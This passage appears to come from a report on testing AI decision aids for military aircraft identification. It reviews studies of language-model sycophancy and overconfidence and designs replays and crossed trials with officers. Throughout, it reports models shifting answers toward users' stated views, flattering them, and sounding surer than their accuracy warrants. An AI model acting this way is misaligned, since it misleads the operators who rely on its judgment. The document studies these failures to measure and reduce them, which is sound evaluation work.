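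The split, like an interaction, depends on the scale. Researchers often measure shifts in probability as changes in log odds, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], where p is the probability. On that scale, the step from 10% to 18% is 0.68 and the step from 18% to 28% is 0.57, so the first step is larger, although it is smaller in percentage points (8 versus 10).

These figures also come only from cases in which the operator was wrong, which makes deference look worse than it is. If the operator states the right view, the error rate might fall from 10% to 3%. With operators who are right 80% of the time, the model would then err on 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 28% = 8% of aircraft, compared with 10% without their views. Deference reduces errors only if operators are right more than 72% of the time. Even then, an officer can no longer treat the model's agreement as independent confirmation.

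*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared the same three conditions on tasks such as predicting how a conversation would end. The researchers asked each model for a probability and measured how far it moved. For GPT-4o mini, a third party's opinion moved the log odds by 0.32, and making it the user's opinion added only 0.08. For Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, a third party's opinion had almost no effect (−0.08), but making it the user's added 0.62. Most of the models tested were small or are now old, so the numbers may not apply to a model that a service would buy today, but they show that two models can shift by similar total amounts for different reasons.

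The third-party version is an imperfect control. Atwell and colleagues point out that quoting only one side may hint at which way the user leans, so some of the 8 points could still be deference to the operator. They used common first names as third parties, but in a military replay the third party needs the same standing as the operator. Otherwise, comparing "I think" with "someone said" would mix the effect of being the operator with the effect of being a trained officer.

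### When the model should defer

A model that never changes its answer is a poor adviser too. Suppose there are two possible identifications, A and B. The model is 70% sure of A, and an operator who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the model's, says B. If the truth is A, the operator says B 20% of the time, and if it is B, 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the model should then hold A with probability

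(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 37%.

The model should therefore change its answer to B, even in cases where A turns out to be correct. If the operator is right only 60% of the time, the model should stay with A when it is 61% confident in A. In general, the model should switch when the operator's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

This gives the evaluator a standard for sycophancy, provided each version of the message asks for a probability. An independent operator who is right with probability r should shift the model's log odds by ln[r ÷ (1 − r)] toward the operator's view, whatever the model's starting probability. The shift is 1.39 for an operator who is right 80% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time. If the model starts at 70% and the 80% operator disagrees, it should drop to about 37%. A model that drops to 20% has moved 17 points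 too far, and one that stays at 70% has failed to use relevant evidence.

The best source for the operators' accuracy is the first answers that officers record before they see any advice. It is harder to establish that an officer's opinion is independent of the model's. An officer who judged the aircraft from the same poor track as the model will tend to make the same mistakes, so the opinion is weaker evidence than the 80% suggests. If the officer is only repeating the model's previous answer, the opinion adds no evidence.

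The standard also helps interpret the 10 points in the worked case. If the operator and the other officer are equally reliable and have seen the same data, their views deserve the same weight, so the model must be giving the wrong weight to at least one of them. It may be giving the operator too much or the other officer too little. The replay cannot show which without a figure for the officers' accuracy.

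Atwell and colleagues built a different Bayesian standard that needs no correct answers. They asked each model how likely an outcome was, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it did not, and how likely the outcome was given the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the last number from the other three, so they could check the answers for consistency. The answers were inconsistent even when nobody stated an opinion. When they asked for the probabilities directly, the typical gap between the model's last answer and the Bayes' rule result ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

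The standard gives the user's opinion no weight, because the "evidence" in its formula is other information, such as the country where an act took place. It can show that an opinion pulled a model away from its own reading of the evidence, but not that the model gave the opinion too much weight. For example, GPT-4o mini's total shift of 0.40 would be about right for an independent user who was correct 60% of the time.

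They also found that a user's opinion could bring a model closer to the Bayesian answer. When GPT-4o mini had underrated the evidence, sycophancy reduced its error by 0.10. When it had overrated the evidence, sycophancy increased its error by about the same amount, but an increase was guaranteed because they counted only cases where the opinion pushed the estimate further in the same direction. The reduction in error suggests that removing a model's sycophancy could expose a second fault that the sycophancy had masked.

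### Deference to users and to other sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy about facts is mostly a general tendency to revise answers in light of new text. On this view, the model gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight but isn't specifically trying to please the user.

One study tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) on multiple-choice questions that the models had already answered correctly. The researchers added a sentence to each question endorsing the wrong option that another model had picked as most plausible. They kept that option fixed and varied whether the endorsement came from the user, an unnamed acquaintance, or a more credible source such as a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool.

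The models followed the user more often than the acquaintance, as in the worked case, but they followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user. They followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

In another test, the prompt stated either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's wrong claim had about the same effect in both conditions. A separate task confirmed that the models understood who would see their answers. This is decent evidence that they were not calculating how to win the user's approval at that moment. It is weaker evidence about where the behavior came from, because training that rewards agreement could create a habit that persists even when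 the user won't see the answer.

The most useful result for an evaluator is the comparison of how often models adopted suggestions from users versus credible sources. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct.

| | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

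Opus 5 did better in the first column, but it also ignored most suggestions from sources that the prompt described as trustworthy, including many correct ones. Sonnet 5 has the opposite problem. If half of the suggestions from trustworthy sources were wrong and it adopted 98% of the total, it must have adopted at least 96% of the wrong ones. An officer would want a model that resists a hunch but accepts a correction from air traffic control, and neither model distinguished the two very well.

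System prompts designed to reduce sycophancy had the same drawback. They made models less likely to follow both users and credible sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four frontier models). The researchers also modified two small open models by setting 1,000 of their billions of weights to zero. They chose these weights using only examples of sycophancy. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the rate of yielding to users from 57% to 38% on new questions with familiar wording. But when a reliable source gave the right answer to a question the model had got wrong, the model's log odds moved toward that answer by only 2.9, compared with 6.1 before the change.

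A replay should therefore include a fifth version of each message, in which the operator passes on good evidence against the model's neutral answer. For example, a model that had called the aircraft hostile should change its answer when the operator says, "Air traffic control has just identified it as a scheduled flight." A vendor has not improved its model if the sycophancy score falls but the model no longer responds to such evidence.

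### Matched opposite nudges

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, define sycophancy more strictly. They add a short sentence to a question, such as "It is certainly the case", and compare the answers with those given after its opposite, "It is certainly not the case". They argue that neither sentence adds any facts, so a model that answers differently is responding to pressure.

Their score is the base-10 logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the rate at which the model gives a chosen answer when nudged toward it, and the denominator is the rate when nudged away. For example, if a model calls aircraft hostile 60% of the time after "it's certainly hostile" and 30% after "it's certainly not hostile", the score is log₁₀(60 ÷ 30) = 0.30. A score of zero means the nudges made no difference on average.

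The study tested six models on 500 items from each of three datasets. On Reddit posts asking who was at fault in a personal dispute, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about 1.3 times as likely to blame the writer when nudged to do so, and Mistral Large 3 was about 3.3 times as likely. Scores were generally higher when the nudge expressed more certainty. Commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A" had the strongest effects, and questions had the weakest. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes went against the user on debate topics, with a score of −0.97 after questions containing "certainly".

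The ratio can exaggerate an effect when one of the rates is zero. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 in one condition of a task that involved choosing the better of two responses, which means it chose the first response about 93% of the time when nudged toward it and never when nudged away. The score looks like a million-to-one effect only because the formula adds one in a million to each rate to avoid dividing by zero. Without this condition, Mistral's average on the task would fall from 1.35 to 0.93. A difference in percentage points would be easier to read.

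Bhalla and Gligorić's interpretation is reasonable for their questions, because a stranger's certainty that video games make children smarter is very weak evidence. But an officer's certainty about an aircraft may be strong evidence, because the officer may have seen something that the message left out. If officers are right 90% of the time when they write "certainly" and 60% when they write "might be", the model should shift its log odds by 2.20 in the first case and 0.41 in the second. A model that responds more strongly to "certainly" could therefore be using its operators' judgment well. Shapira and colleagues' account allows for this, since it treats a stated belief as weak evidence, but they do not say how much weight it deserves either. In a trial, that weight can be estimated from the officers' record.

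### Shifts in tone and in obedience

Counting wrong identifications misses cases where the model keeps its answer but softens it. After the officer disagrees, the model might still call the aircraft an airliner but change "almost certainly" to "possibly". *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures such shifts by having two language models judge the user's message and the reply. For each text, they estimate what its writer would consider a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if a claim is true. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log odds on the user's. At a score of 20, the model's expressed belief moves a fifth as far as the user's.

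The study tested 18 models on 349 claims with 32 prompts each, excluding any prompt that seemed to contain new evidence. Some prompts asked about the claim, and others gave the model a task that assumed the claim was true.

| | Score when the user asks | Score when the user assigns a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

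Suppose GLM-5.2 would give a claim a 50% probability if the user had no view. As the user's apparent belief rises from 20% to 80%, the model's answer rises from about 40% to 60% if its score is 28, and from about 27% to 73% if its score is 70.

Every model deferred more when it had a task to complete. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth clearly mattered, so the increase isn't just ordinary helpfulness. Officers routinely give models tasks like "Draft the contact report for the hostile aircraft," which assumes the aircraft is hostile. A replay limited to questions like "What is this aircraft?", which leave the identification open, could miss most of a model's sycophancy. A model could respond well to the task by drafting the report and pointing out that the track matches a scheduled flight.

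The scores are better for ranking models than for setting a pass mark. When each of the two judges was used alone, task scores were 6 to 34 points higher with one than with the other, but the ranking hardly changed. A model with completely rigid beliefs would also score well.

### Measuring overconfidence

Overconfidence needs a separate calculation because it concerns how sure the model sounds, regardless of the cause. The evaluator groups answers by stated probability and compares that probability with the share of answers in the group that were right. If a model states 95% confidence in its answers on 100 aircraft and is right on 70, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Without the grouping, a model that is overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones could look perfectly calibrated on average.

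The Brier score combines these results into one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each answer and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so a lower score is better. The three imaginary models below are each right on 70 of 100 aircraft.

| Stated probability | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on every aircraft | 25 points | 0.27 |
| 70% on every aircraft | None | 0.21 |
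| 90% on 50 aircraft (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | None | 0.17 |

The second and third models are both perfectly calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities match how often they are right. The third has a better Brier score because officers can tell from its confidence which answers to check. A poor Brier score therefore doesn't prove overconfidence, so the evaluator should also report the gap in each group.

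Many models will describe their certainty in words. Asking for a percentage is convenient, but the number may not match how certain the text that officers read sounds, and it depends on how the question is phrased. Atwell and colleagues found that the inconsistency in GPT-4o mini's answers rose from 0.20 to 0.42 when they asked how many times out of ten it would call a statement true instead of asking for a probability.

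Working from the model's usual text is safer. The evaluator can collect every answer containing "almost certainly" and count how many were right, then ask officers who have not seen the results what probability the phrase conveys to them. If they read it as 95% and the model was right 70% of the time, they overestimate the accuracy of those answers by 25 percentage points. The fair-bet method can process thousands of answers this way, but it uses language models as judges. Their readings correlated at 0.77 with the consensus of human readers for a typical set of replies, so officers should check a sample.

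The evaluator should measure calibration on the mix of messages that officers actually send. Replays that use only officers' wrong views would make almost any model that gives weight to those views look overconfident, because the model's input doesn't show that the evaluator has removed every case in which the officers were right.

### Passing one test and failing the other

Consider two models used by officers who judge 60% of a set of aircraft correctly. Model P adopts the officer's stated view and gives it a probability of 60%. Model Q ignores the officer.

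| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the message states no view | 80% | 70% |
| Stated probability in those answers | 80% | 95% |
| Right when the officer states a view | 60% | 70% |
| Stated probability in those answers | 60% | 95% |
| Answers that change when the view is reversed | All | None |

Model P is calibrated but completely sycophantic. Its stated probabilities are accurate in both conditions, so it would pass a calibration test, but an officer who states a view loses the benefit of a better adviser. Model Q is overconfident, but it would get a perfect score on a sycophancy test because it stays steady whether or not the officer states a view.

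Model Q is easier to fix. If it is right 70% of the time when it states 95%, the interface can display 70% instead. The same kind of correction does not reduce deference. Atwell and colleagues corrected their models' probabilities by multiplying the odds by the same factor before and after the user stated an opinion. The factor cancels out when they subtract one log odds from the other, so their sycophancy scores hardly changed (from 0.398 to 0.402 for GPT-4o mini). Model P needs retraining or a procedure that keeps the officer's view out of the message.

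### Limits of a replay

A replay is most reliable for a single answer. Suppose the officer's second recorded message was "Agreed, what's it likely to target?" If the model now calls the aircraft an airliner in its first answer, that message no longer makes sense. The evaluator can still test the model's answer to the second message by restoring the original conversation up to that point, but this doesn't show how the new conversation would have continued. A simulated operator could continue it, as in the multi-turn tests of *FIGS* (2026), but the later messages would then come from a language model rather than an officer. Restoring the original conversation is also a problem when testing a new model, because the model receives another model's answers as if it had written them itself.

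The results apply only to the model version and system prompt tested. Bhalla and Gligorić found that adding "Do not be sycophantic" reduced the effect of nudges in some models and increased it in Llama 4 Scout. A longer prompt with ten worked examples, which made the model consider its answer under the opposite suggestion, cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02 for the most confident nudges. Changing a service's system prompt could therefore invalidate earlier replay results. Repeating the replay takes little work because the messages already exist, but officers may phrase their messages differently once they get used to a new model.

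Models may also behave differently when a message looks like a test. Shapira and colleagues' comparison of audiences does not address this problem, because they told the model in both conditions that it was taking part in an evaluation. Their questions also ended with an instruction to return only a letter, which few officers would write. Real messages, with their typing errors and abbreviations, should look less artificial if the edited versions keep the same style.

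The evaluator can check part of this by replaying the unedited messages on the same model version and comparing the answers with those from the live sessions. If the error rates differ by more than chance would explain, something about the replay is changing the model's behavior, and the comparisons between edited versions are suspect. A match would show only that the model behaves the same way in the replay as in the trial, and it could have recognized both as tests.

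## Varying the model and the operators' procedure in one trial

Prepared advice and replays each hold one side of the exchange fixed. In the field, the officers and the model respond to each other, so a service that wants to know how many errors a change would prevent has to test it with both present. A crossed trial tests two changes at once by running each of two versions of the model under each of two operator procedures. The four error rates let the evaluator calculate the model's contribution, the operators' contribution and the interaction.

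### Running the trial

1. Prepare the versions. The evaluator makes two versions of the model that differ in one disposition, such as sycophancy, and replays recorded messages through both to confirm the difference.
2. Write the procedures. Under the ordinary procedure, one officer questions the model and reports an identification. The other procedure adds the second officer's independent check. A written rule settles what happens when the two officers disagree.
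3. Assign the combinations at random. Chance decides which crews follow which procedure and which version of the model they use.
4. Conceal the version. Both versions have the same name and the same screen, and the staff who brief the crews and score the results do not know which is which.
5. Run the same scenarios under all four combinations. The software saves the first officer's answer before the second officer's arrives.
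6. Compare the four error rates.

It is usually better to assign the procedure to a whole crew, because officers who do checks in the morning may keep doing them informally in the afternoon. The model version can change between sessions, so that each crew serves as its own comparison. This requires fewer crews but gives them less time to form habits with either version.

Saving the first officer's answer separately shows how the check works. If first officers make the same errors under both procedures, the whole benefit comes from the second officer catching mistakes. If they make more errors when they know someone will check, they are taking less care, and the second officer has to correct more errors than this adds for the check to help.

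A second officer would catch some mistakes even without a model. The evaluator can measure this effect by adding crews that work without a model under both procedures. If the check lowers the error rate by 4 percentage points in these crews and by 10 in crews with the standard model, then 6 of the 10 points depend on the model being in use.

The same design can separate model overconfidence from automation bias, which produced identical counts in the first section's example. Both versions give the same identifications, but one always words them as almost certain, while the other uses tentative wording when it is likely to be wrong. If officers make fewer errors with the second version, the false certainty was misleading them. If their errors stay the same, they are probably ignoring the model's warnings, and better-calibrated wording will not help them much.

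### Making the versions

The quickest way to vary the model is to change its system prompt. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made a chatbot more sycophantic by adding one sentence: "Help them feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide." Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, wrote longer prompts for three versions of GPT-5.4-mini, labeled objective, soft-sycophantic and hard-sycophantic, and used a fourth version with no added prompt as a baseline. A prompt is easy to write and remove, and a service can deploy it without retraining the model.

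Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the desired behavior. It may come closest to what a vendor would deliver, but it changes the model's weights, and the effects are hard to confine to one disposition. When Shapira and colleagues edited weights to reduce sycophancy, they also made the model less responsive to reliable sources.

The evaluator can also rewrite the answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) took replies in which GPT-4o sided with the user in a personal dispute and had the model rewrite each one to reach the opposite verdict in the same style. This gives the evaluator close control over what people read, but people cannot get answers to follow-up questions from fixed replies.

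In a live trial, a second language model could rewrite each answer before the officer sees it. This suits trials of stated certainty, because the rewrite can change "almost certainly" to "probably" without changing the identification. Answers in the other arm should also be rewritten, with their stated certainty unchanged, because otherwise the two versions will differ in speed and style as well.

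### Checking that only one trait changed

Before any crew takes part, the evaluator can replay the same messages through both versions. The table shows a satisfactory result with invented figures.

| Message replayed | Standard version | Less sycophantic version |
|---|---|---|
| No view stated | 10% wrong | 10% wrong |
| Officer states the wrong view | 28% wrong | 13% wrong |
| Officer states the right view | 3% wrong | 7% wrong |
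| Officer passes on good evidence against the model's answer | 95% accept it | 94% accept it |
| Average length of an answer | 80 words | 78 words |

The first row tests ability, and a difference there would mean that the new version had also become better or worse at identifying aircraft.

Naveed and Fain ran a check of this kind with published benchmarks and found that the prompts had a very large effect on how the model handled pressure but almost none on its accuracy on general knowledge questions. On MMLU-Pro, which tested general knowledge without any pressure from a user, all four versions scored between 53% and 54.3%. On TruthfulQA, where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, final accuracy was 81.9% for the objective version, 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for soft-sycophantic and 8.7% for hard-sycophantic.

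A less sycophantic model also gains less from officers who are right (third row of the table). If officers are right about 80% of the aircraft, the standard version will be wrong on 8.0% of the aircraft, as in the replay example, and the new version on 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 13% = 8.2%. A trial on these aircraft might therefore find no difference in team error between two versions that behave very differently. To avoid this, the scenarios should include many cases where officers tend to start out wrong, and the evaluator should report those cases separately.

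In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) set a stricter rule for two chatbots that helped novices fix faulty machine learning code. The chatbots should differ as much as possible when the user held a misconception and be indistinguishable otherwise. The researchers gave the solutions to another language model, which identified the user's misconceptions for the chatbots. This allows a clean comparison, but a deployed model lacks this help, so a trial with versions like these would probably overstate what a real reduction in sycophancy could achieve.

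Tone and certainty are harder to hold constant than ability. Naveed and Fain's objective prompt told the model to resist social pressure, but also to skip praise, keep answers short and admit uncertainty. The hard-sycophantic prompt told it to be warm and to avoid saying "I don't know" if that might make the user less confident. The versions therefore differed in sycophancy, warmth and expressed certainty, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate agreement from conversational style.

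Conlon and Schwardmann's single sentence caused fewer side effects. The chatbot's side of a conversation averaged 168 words in the ordinary version and 161 in the more sycophantic one. The ordinary version was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and the sentence increased that gap to 59 points. But the sentence also made the chatbot more flattering in all 30 tasks. The balance of arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did, which suggests that the change in tone was not the main cause of the results.

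When two traits tend to change together, the evaluator can vary them separately. Cheng and colleagues wrote each verdict in both a warm, informal style and a machine-like one, making four replies to each dispute. The style did not significantly affect how people judged the dispute, though it had some effect on how they rated the AI. A military evaluator could do the same with a curt and a courteous version of each answer, but the trial would need more arms.

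### Three experiments that randomized sycophancy

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 US adults, who each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as dividing money between savings and shares or estimating a tax bill. People first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to have no chat, a chat with the ordinary version of the model or a chat with a more sycophantic version. Each person experienced all three conditions without knowing which version they had. The chats lasted about three minutes and opened with a prepared message stating the person's leaning. People edited only 14% of these messages before sending them.

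The ordinary version brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. The more sycophantic version brought them only 0.03 closer, which could be chance. So sycophancy influenced people's decisions, but the ordinary chatbot was useful despite it. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. A military evaluator who finds sycophancy in a replay therefore can't conclude from that alone that the model makes its crews worse.

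Seven of the tasks had a correct answer, so the researchers could measure error and certainty separately. The table gives the changes compared with no chat, in standard deviations, adjusted for differences between people and tasks.

| | Error, tasks with a correct answer | Certainty, tasks with a correct answer | Certainty, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | −0.12 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
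| More sycophantic version | −0.04 | +0.17 | +0.19 |

The more sycophantic version seems to have made people more certain while helping them less, but only part of this pattern is well supported. The difference in error is uncertain (p = 0.09) and almost disappears without the adjustment (−0.12 versus −0.10). The difference in certainty is clear only for the tasks without a correct answer. Even there, the chatbot's agreement may not be the cause, because the added sentence included an instruction to make people feel confident.

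The experiment also tested the same sentence with two underlying models. It widened the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.27 standard deviations with GPT-5.2 but by only 0.08 with GPT-4o. An evaluator who reuses a prompt after a model update should therefore repeat the checks.

Cheng and colleagues found larger effects in disputes between people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined being the writer in one of four disputes where Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a single AI reply. Those whose reply sided with the writer rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were 1.45 points less willing to apologize or make amends. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a live model for eight rounds. The differences were in the same direction but smaller, at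 1.04 and 0.49 points.

These figures probably overstate the effect of sycophancy. The researchers told the sycophantic live model to treat the person's actions as justified and the other model to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second model was therefore biased in the opposite direction, and because there was no group without an AI, the 1.04 points could come mostly from flattery or mostly from condemnation. The equivalent mistake in a military trial would be to compare a model that always agrees with the officer with one that always disagrees.

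Naveed and Fain assigned each participant to one of their four versions. In one study, 200 people discussed three policy topics, such as a four-day workweek. In the other, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from the AI. People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the baseline, though this result weakened once Naveed and Fain allowed for the number of outcomes tested. The quality of the final emails hardly differed between versions, and the estimates make a difference of more than about 0.2 points on the five-point scale unlikely.

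The effects may be small partly because the tasks involved few mistaken beliefs for the AI to correct. The novices in Bo and colleagues' experiment had many, and they did significantly worse and corrected fewer of them with the more sycophantic chatbot. The experiment had only 24 participants, so the size of that effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that sycophancy does most harm when users start out wrong and the model could have corrected them.

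### What nobody varied

None of the three experiments varied the operators' procedure. Conlon and Schwardmann had everyone state a leaning before the chat, and Naveed and Fain had everyone in the writing study get feedback at least twice. No experiment required participants to consult a second person or check the evidence independently in only some conditions. When the researchers crossed sycophancy with another factor, that factor was mostly another feature of the adviser, such as its tone or the underlying model.

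The nearest exception is Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), the journal version of the research on disputes. It adds an experiment in which the researchers told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. This resembles a change in procedure, because a service can also decide what to tell its officers about a source. The label made no significant difference to how people judged the dispute. This result is a reason to doubt that an "AI-generated" notice would protect officers from flattery, but it provides little evidence about a check that makes someone look at the track again.

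These experiments therefore do not show whether an independent check removes the errors that a sycophantic model adds, and the error rates of 24%, 14%, 15% and 12% used earlier are still invented. The check could work well, because the second officer never sees the model's flattering answer. It could also work badly if both officers have the same training, look at the same ambiguous track and form the same wrong suspicion. The experiments also used students or members of the public, who worked without a crew, a commander or an approaching aircraft. A crossed trial with military crews would give the first direct evidence of whether the check works.

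### Why favorable ratings do not clear a model

Trials often include a questionnaire, which is a natural way to cover the Department of Defense manual's requirement to evaluate whether there is confidence between user and system. But officers may like a model because it agrees with them. The table shows how people rated the more sycophantic version in four studies.

| Study | Comparison | Ratings of the more sycophantic version |
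|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirming against condemning | Quality 9% higher, willingness to use it again 13% higher |
| Naveed and Fain | Baseline against objective | Trust 0.52 points higher, satisfaction 0.64 points higher (of 5) |
| Naveed and Fain | Hard-sycophantic against baseline | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic against ordinary | Usefulness 0.07 points lower (of 5) |
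| Bo and colleagues | High against low sycophancy | About the same |

People do not always prefer more flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment they liked the extra sycophancy slightly less, and in Naveed and Fain's they did not reward it. Ordinary models may already agree with people about as much as people want, which would fit all five rows. More agreement would then not improve a model's ratings, while contradicting people would lower them. If so, ratings are least able to detect the ordinary level of sycophancy, which is the level a service is most likely to buy.

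If a program office required an average of at least 4 out of 5 for both trust and satisfaction, the baseline in Naveed and Fain's discussion study would pass with 4.26 and 4.41, and the objective version would fail with 3.73 and 3.76. An office that relied on the questionnaire alone would therefore reject the more reliable model, since the objective version kept to the truth under pressure 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline. The ratings and the accuracy scores come from different tasks, so the study does not show that people preferred wrong answers. The objective version may also have lost points for being blunt, so a more courteous version might pass.

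A high operator rating is evidence against sycophancy only if a non-sycophantic model is more likely to earn it than a sycophantic one. In these studies, the non-sycophantic model was equally or less likely to do so, except for the tiny difference in usefulness. Operator ratings therefore cannot establish whether a model is sycophantic.

Asking officers whether the model flattered them is not much better. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, 71% of participants said they noticed no difference between the two chatbots, though they had done worse with one of them. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other one. People who do notice sycophancy may not hold it against the adviser. In Maier, Wong and colleagues' *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with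 either an AI or a person. They rated the AI advisers as both more sycophantic and more trustworthy, although the advice did not change how much they gave.

Officers' confidence in their own decisions is also a poor substitute, because both of Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbots raised it, including the one that may have helped less. Officers might judge a model better than these participants did if they learned after each session which identifications had been wrong, and this would be worth testing. Questionnaires are still useful for checking whether the screen is confusing or the workload too high, and a crossed trial can measure how well their other answers reflect performance. If crews give both versions the same score for trust but make more errors with one of them, the trust score does not reflect the difference in this group of officers.

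### Whether an altered model is a fair test

One of the two model versions in this design is the one the service will field, and crews who use it under the ordinary procedure produce the same score that a conventional evaluation would. The other arms show what that score would have been with a different model or procedure. Some testers will object that an operational evaluation should test the system being fielded, and that results from a deliberately altered model describe something nobody will use. This would be a serious problem if both versions were altered.

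Conlon and Schwardmann kept an ordinary version of the model for comparison, as did Naveed and Fain. Cheng and colleagues did not, but they confirmed that their sycophantic live model endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

The objection has more force when the altered version is the more sycophantic one. A prompt can easily make a model worse, and the comparison will show whether crews are vulnerable to sycophancy, but not how many errors the fielded model's own sycophancy causes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's results, raising the chatbot's bias toward supporting arguments from 29 to 59 percentage points reduced its moderating effect by about 0.18 standard deviations. If the relationship were linear, removing the original 29 points would strengthen the effect by about the same amount, but they did not test a version without that bias. A trial with a less sycophantic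 version directly measures the errors that the fielded model's sycophancy causes. If that version is the fielded model with a better system prompt, the service could also adopt it the following week.

A trial that uses a deliberately worse version of the model should stay in simulation, and the researchers should tell the crews about it afterwards. Cheng and colleagues told their participants at the end that the AI's stance had been part of the experiment, not a real judgment of them. Officers need this debriefing even more, because without it they may return to duty trusting a model that spent two days agreeing with them.

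## Detecting a feedback loop between model and operator

A crossed trial compares how sessions end, but a feedback loop develops during them. Suppose an officer is fairly sure that track 12 is an airliner but has noticed that it left its usual route.

1. The officer writes, "Track 12 has left the airway. Could it be hostile?"
2. The model gives two reasons why a hostile aircraft might do that.
3. The officer counts these reasons as a second opinion, although the model raised them only because the officer had mentioned the possibility.
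4. The officer writes, "It's looking hostile. What is it likely to target?"
5. The model names two nearby bases, and its answer now takes the attack for granted.

The mistake is in step 3, where the officer's own hint comes back looking like independent evidence. The radar shows nothing new, and nobody has learned anything else about the aircraft.

### A linear model of the loop

Simple arithmetic shows how far this feedback can go. Suppose the officer initially leans toward "hostile" with log odds of 1, or about 73% certainty. The model takes on a fraction b of the officer's lean, and the officer adds a fraction a of the model's.

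With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the model first leans 0.5 toward "hostile". The officer adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and now leans 1.3. The model's lean therefore rises by another 0.15, and the officer adds another 0.09. Each round adds ab = 0.3 times as much as the round before, so the officer's lean approaches

1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − ab) = 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43.

The officer ends up about 81% sure. If either share is zero, the growth stops. The model can still persuade the officer of its own view when b is zero, and the officer can still persuade the model when a is zero, but neither influence reinforces itself.

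The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Both shares stay the same throughout. A real officer might become suspicious of a model that always agrees.
- No new evidence arrives, and the model has no view of its own.
- The product ab is less than 1. Otherwise the lean grows without limit.
- The officer responds only to what is new in each answer. An officer who counts every answer in full as fresh evidence multiplies the lean by 1.3 each time, and is 98% sure after five exchanges.

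In the worked case, 0.30 of the total growth of 0.43 comes from the first exchange. An evaluator who looks only for rising confidence late in a session could miss most of the effect.

Multiplying officers' leanings also only makes them surer of the answers they already favor, right or wrong, so the number of wrong identifications may not change. It does change if officers act only above a threshold. If they must be 80% sure before reporting an attack, for example, the loop would make an officer who only suspected an attack sure enough to report it. The number can also change if an officer voices a passing doubt, as in the opening example, and the model builds on that doubt instead of on what the officer mainly believes.

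An evaluator can estimate the share *a* from a trial with prepared advice and the share *b* from a replay, as long as both use log odds. If officers' leans grow much more in live sessions than these shares predict, one of the assumptions is probably wrong, and the last is a good one to check first.

### Why careful reasoning does not prevent it

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a perfectly rational person can make the mistake in step 3. The person states a hypothesis, and the AI replies with evidence typical of that hypothesis instead of evidence drawn from the world. The person then applies Bayes' rule correctly, but assumes that the evidence didn't depend on what they said.

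Suppose 100 officers each think there is a 60% chance that an aircraft is hostile. Sixty ask the model about an attack and 40 ask about an airliner, and the model shows each one a report typical of the possibility they raised. Reports about hostile aircraft are alarming 80% of the time, and reports about airliners 20% of the time. So 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 officers see an alarming report and, using Bayes' rule, raise their estimate from 60% to 86%. The other 44 see a reassuring report and lower their estimate to 27%.

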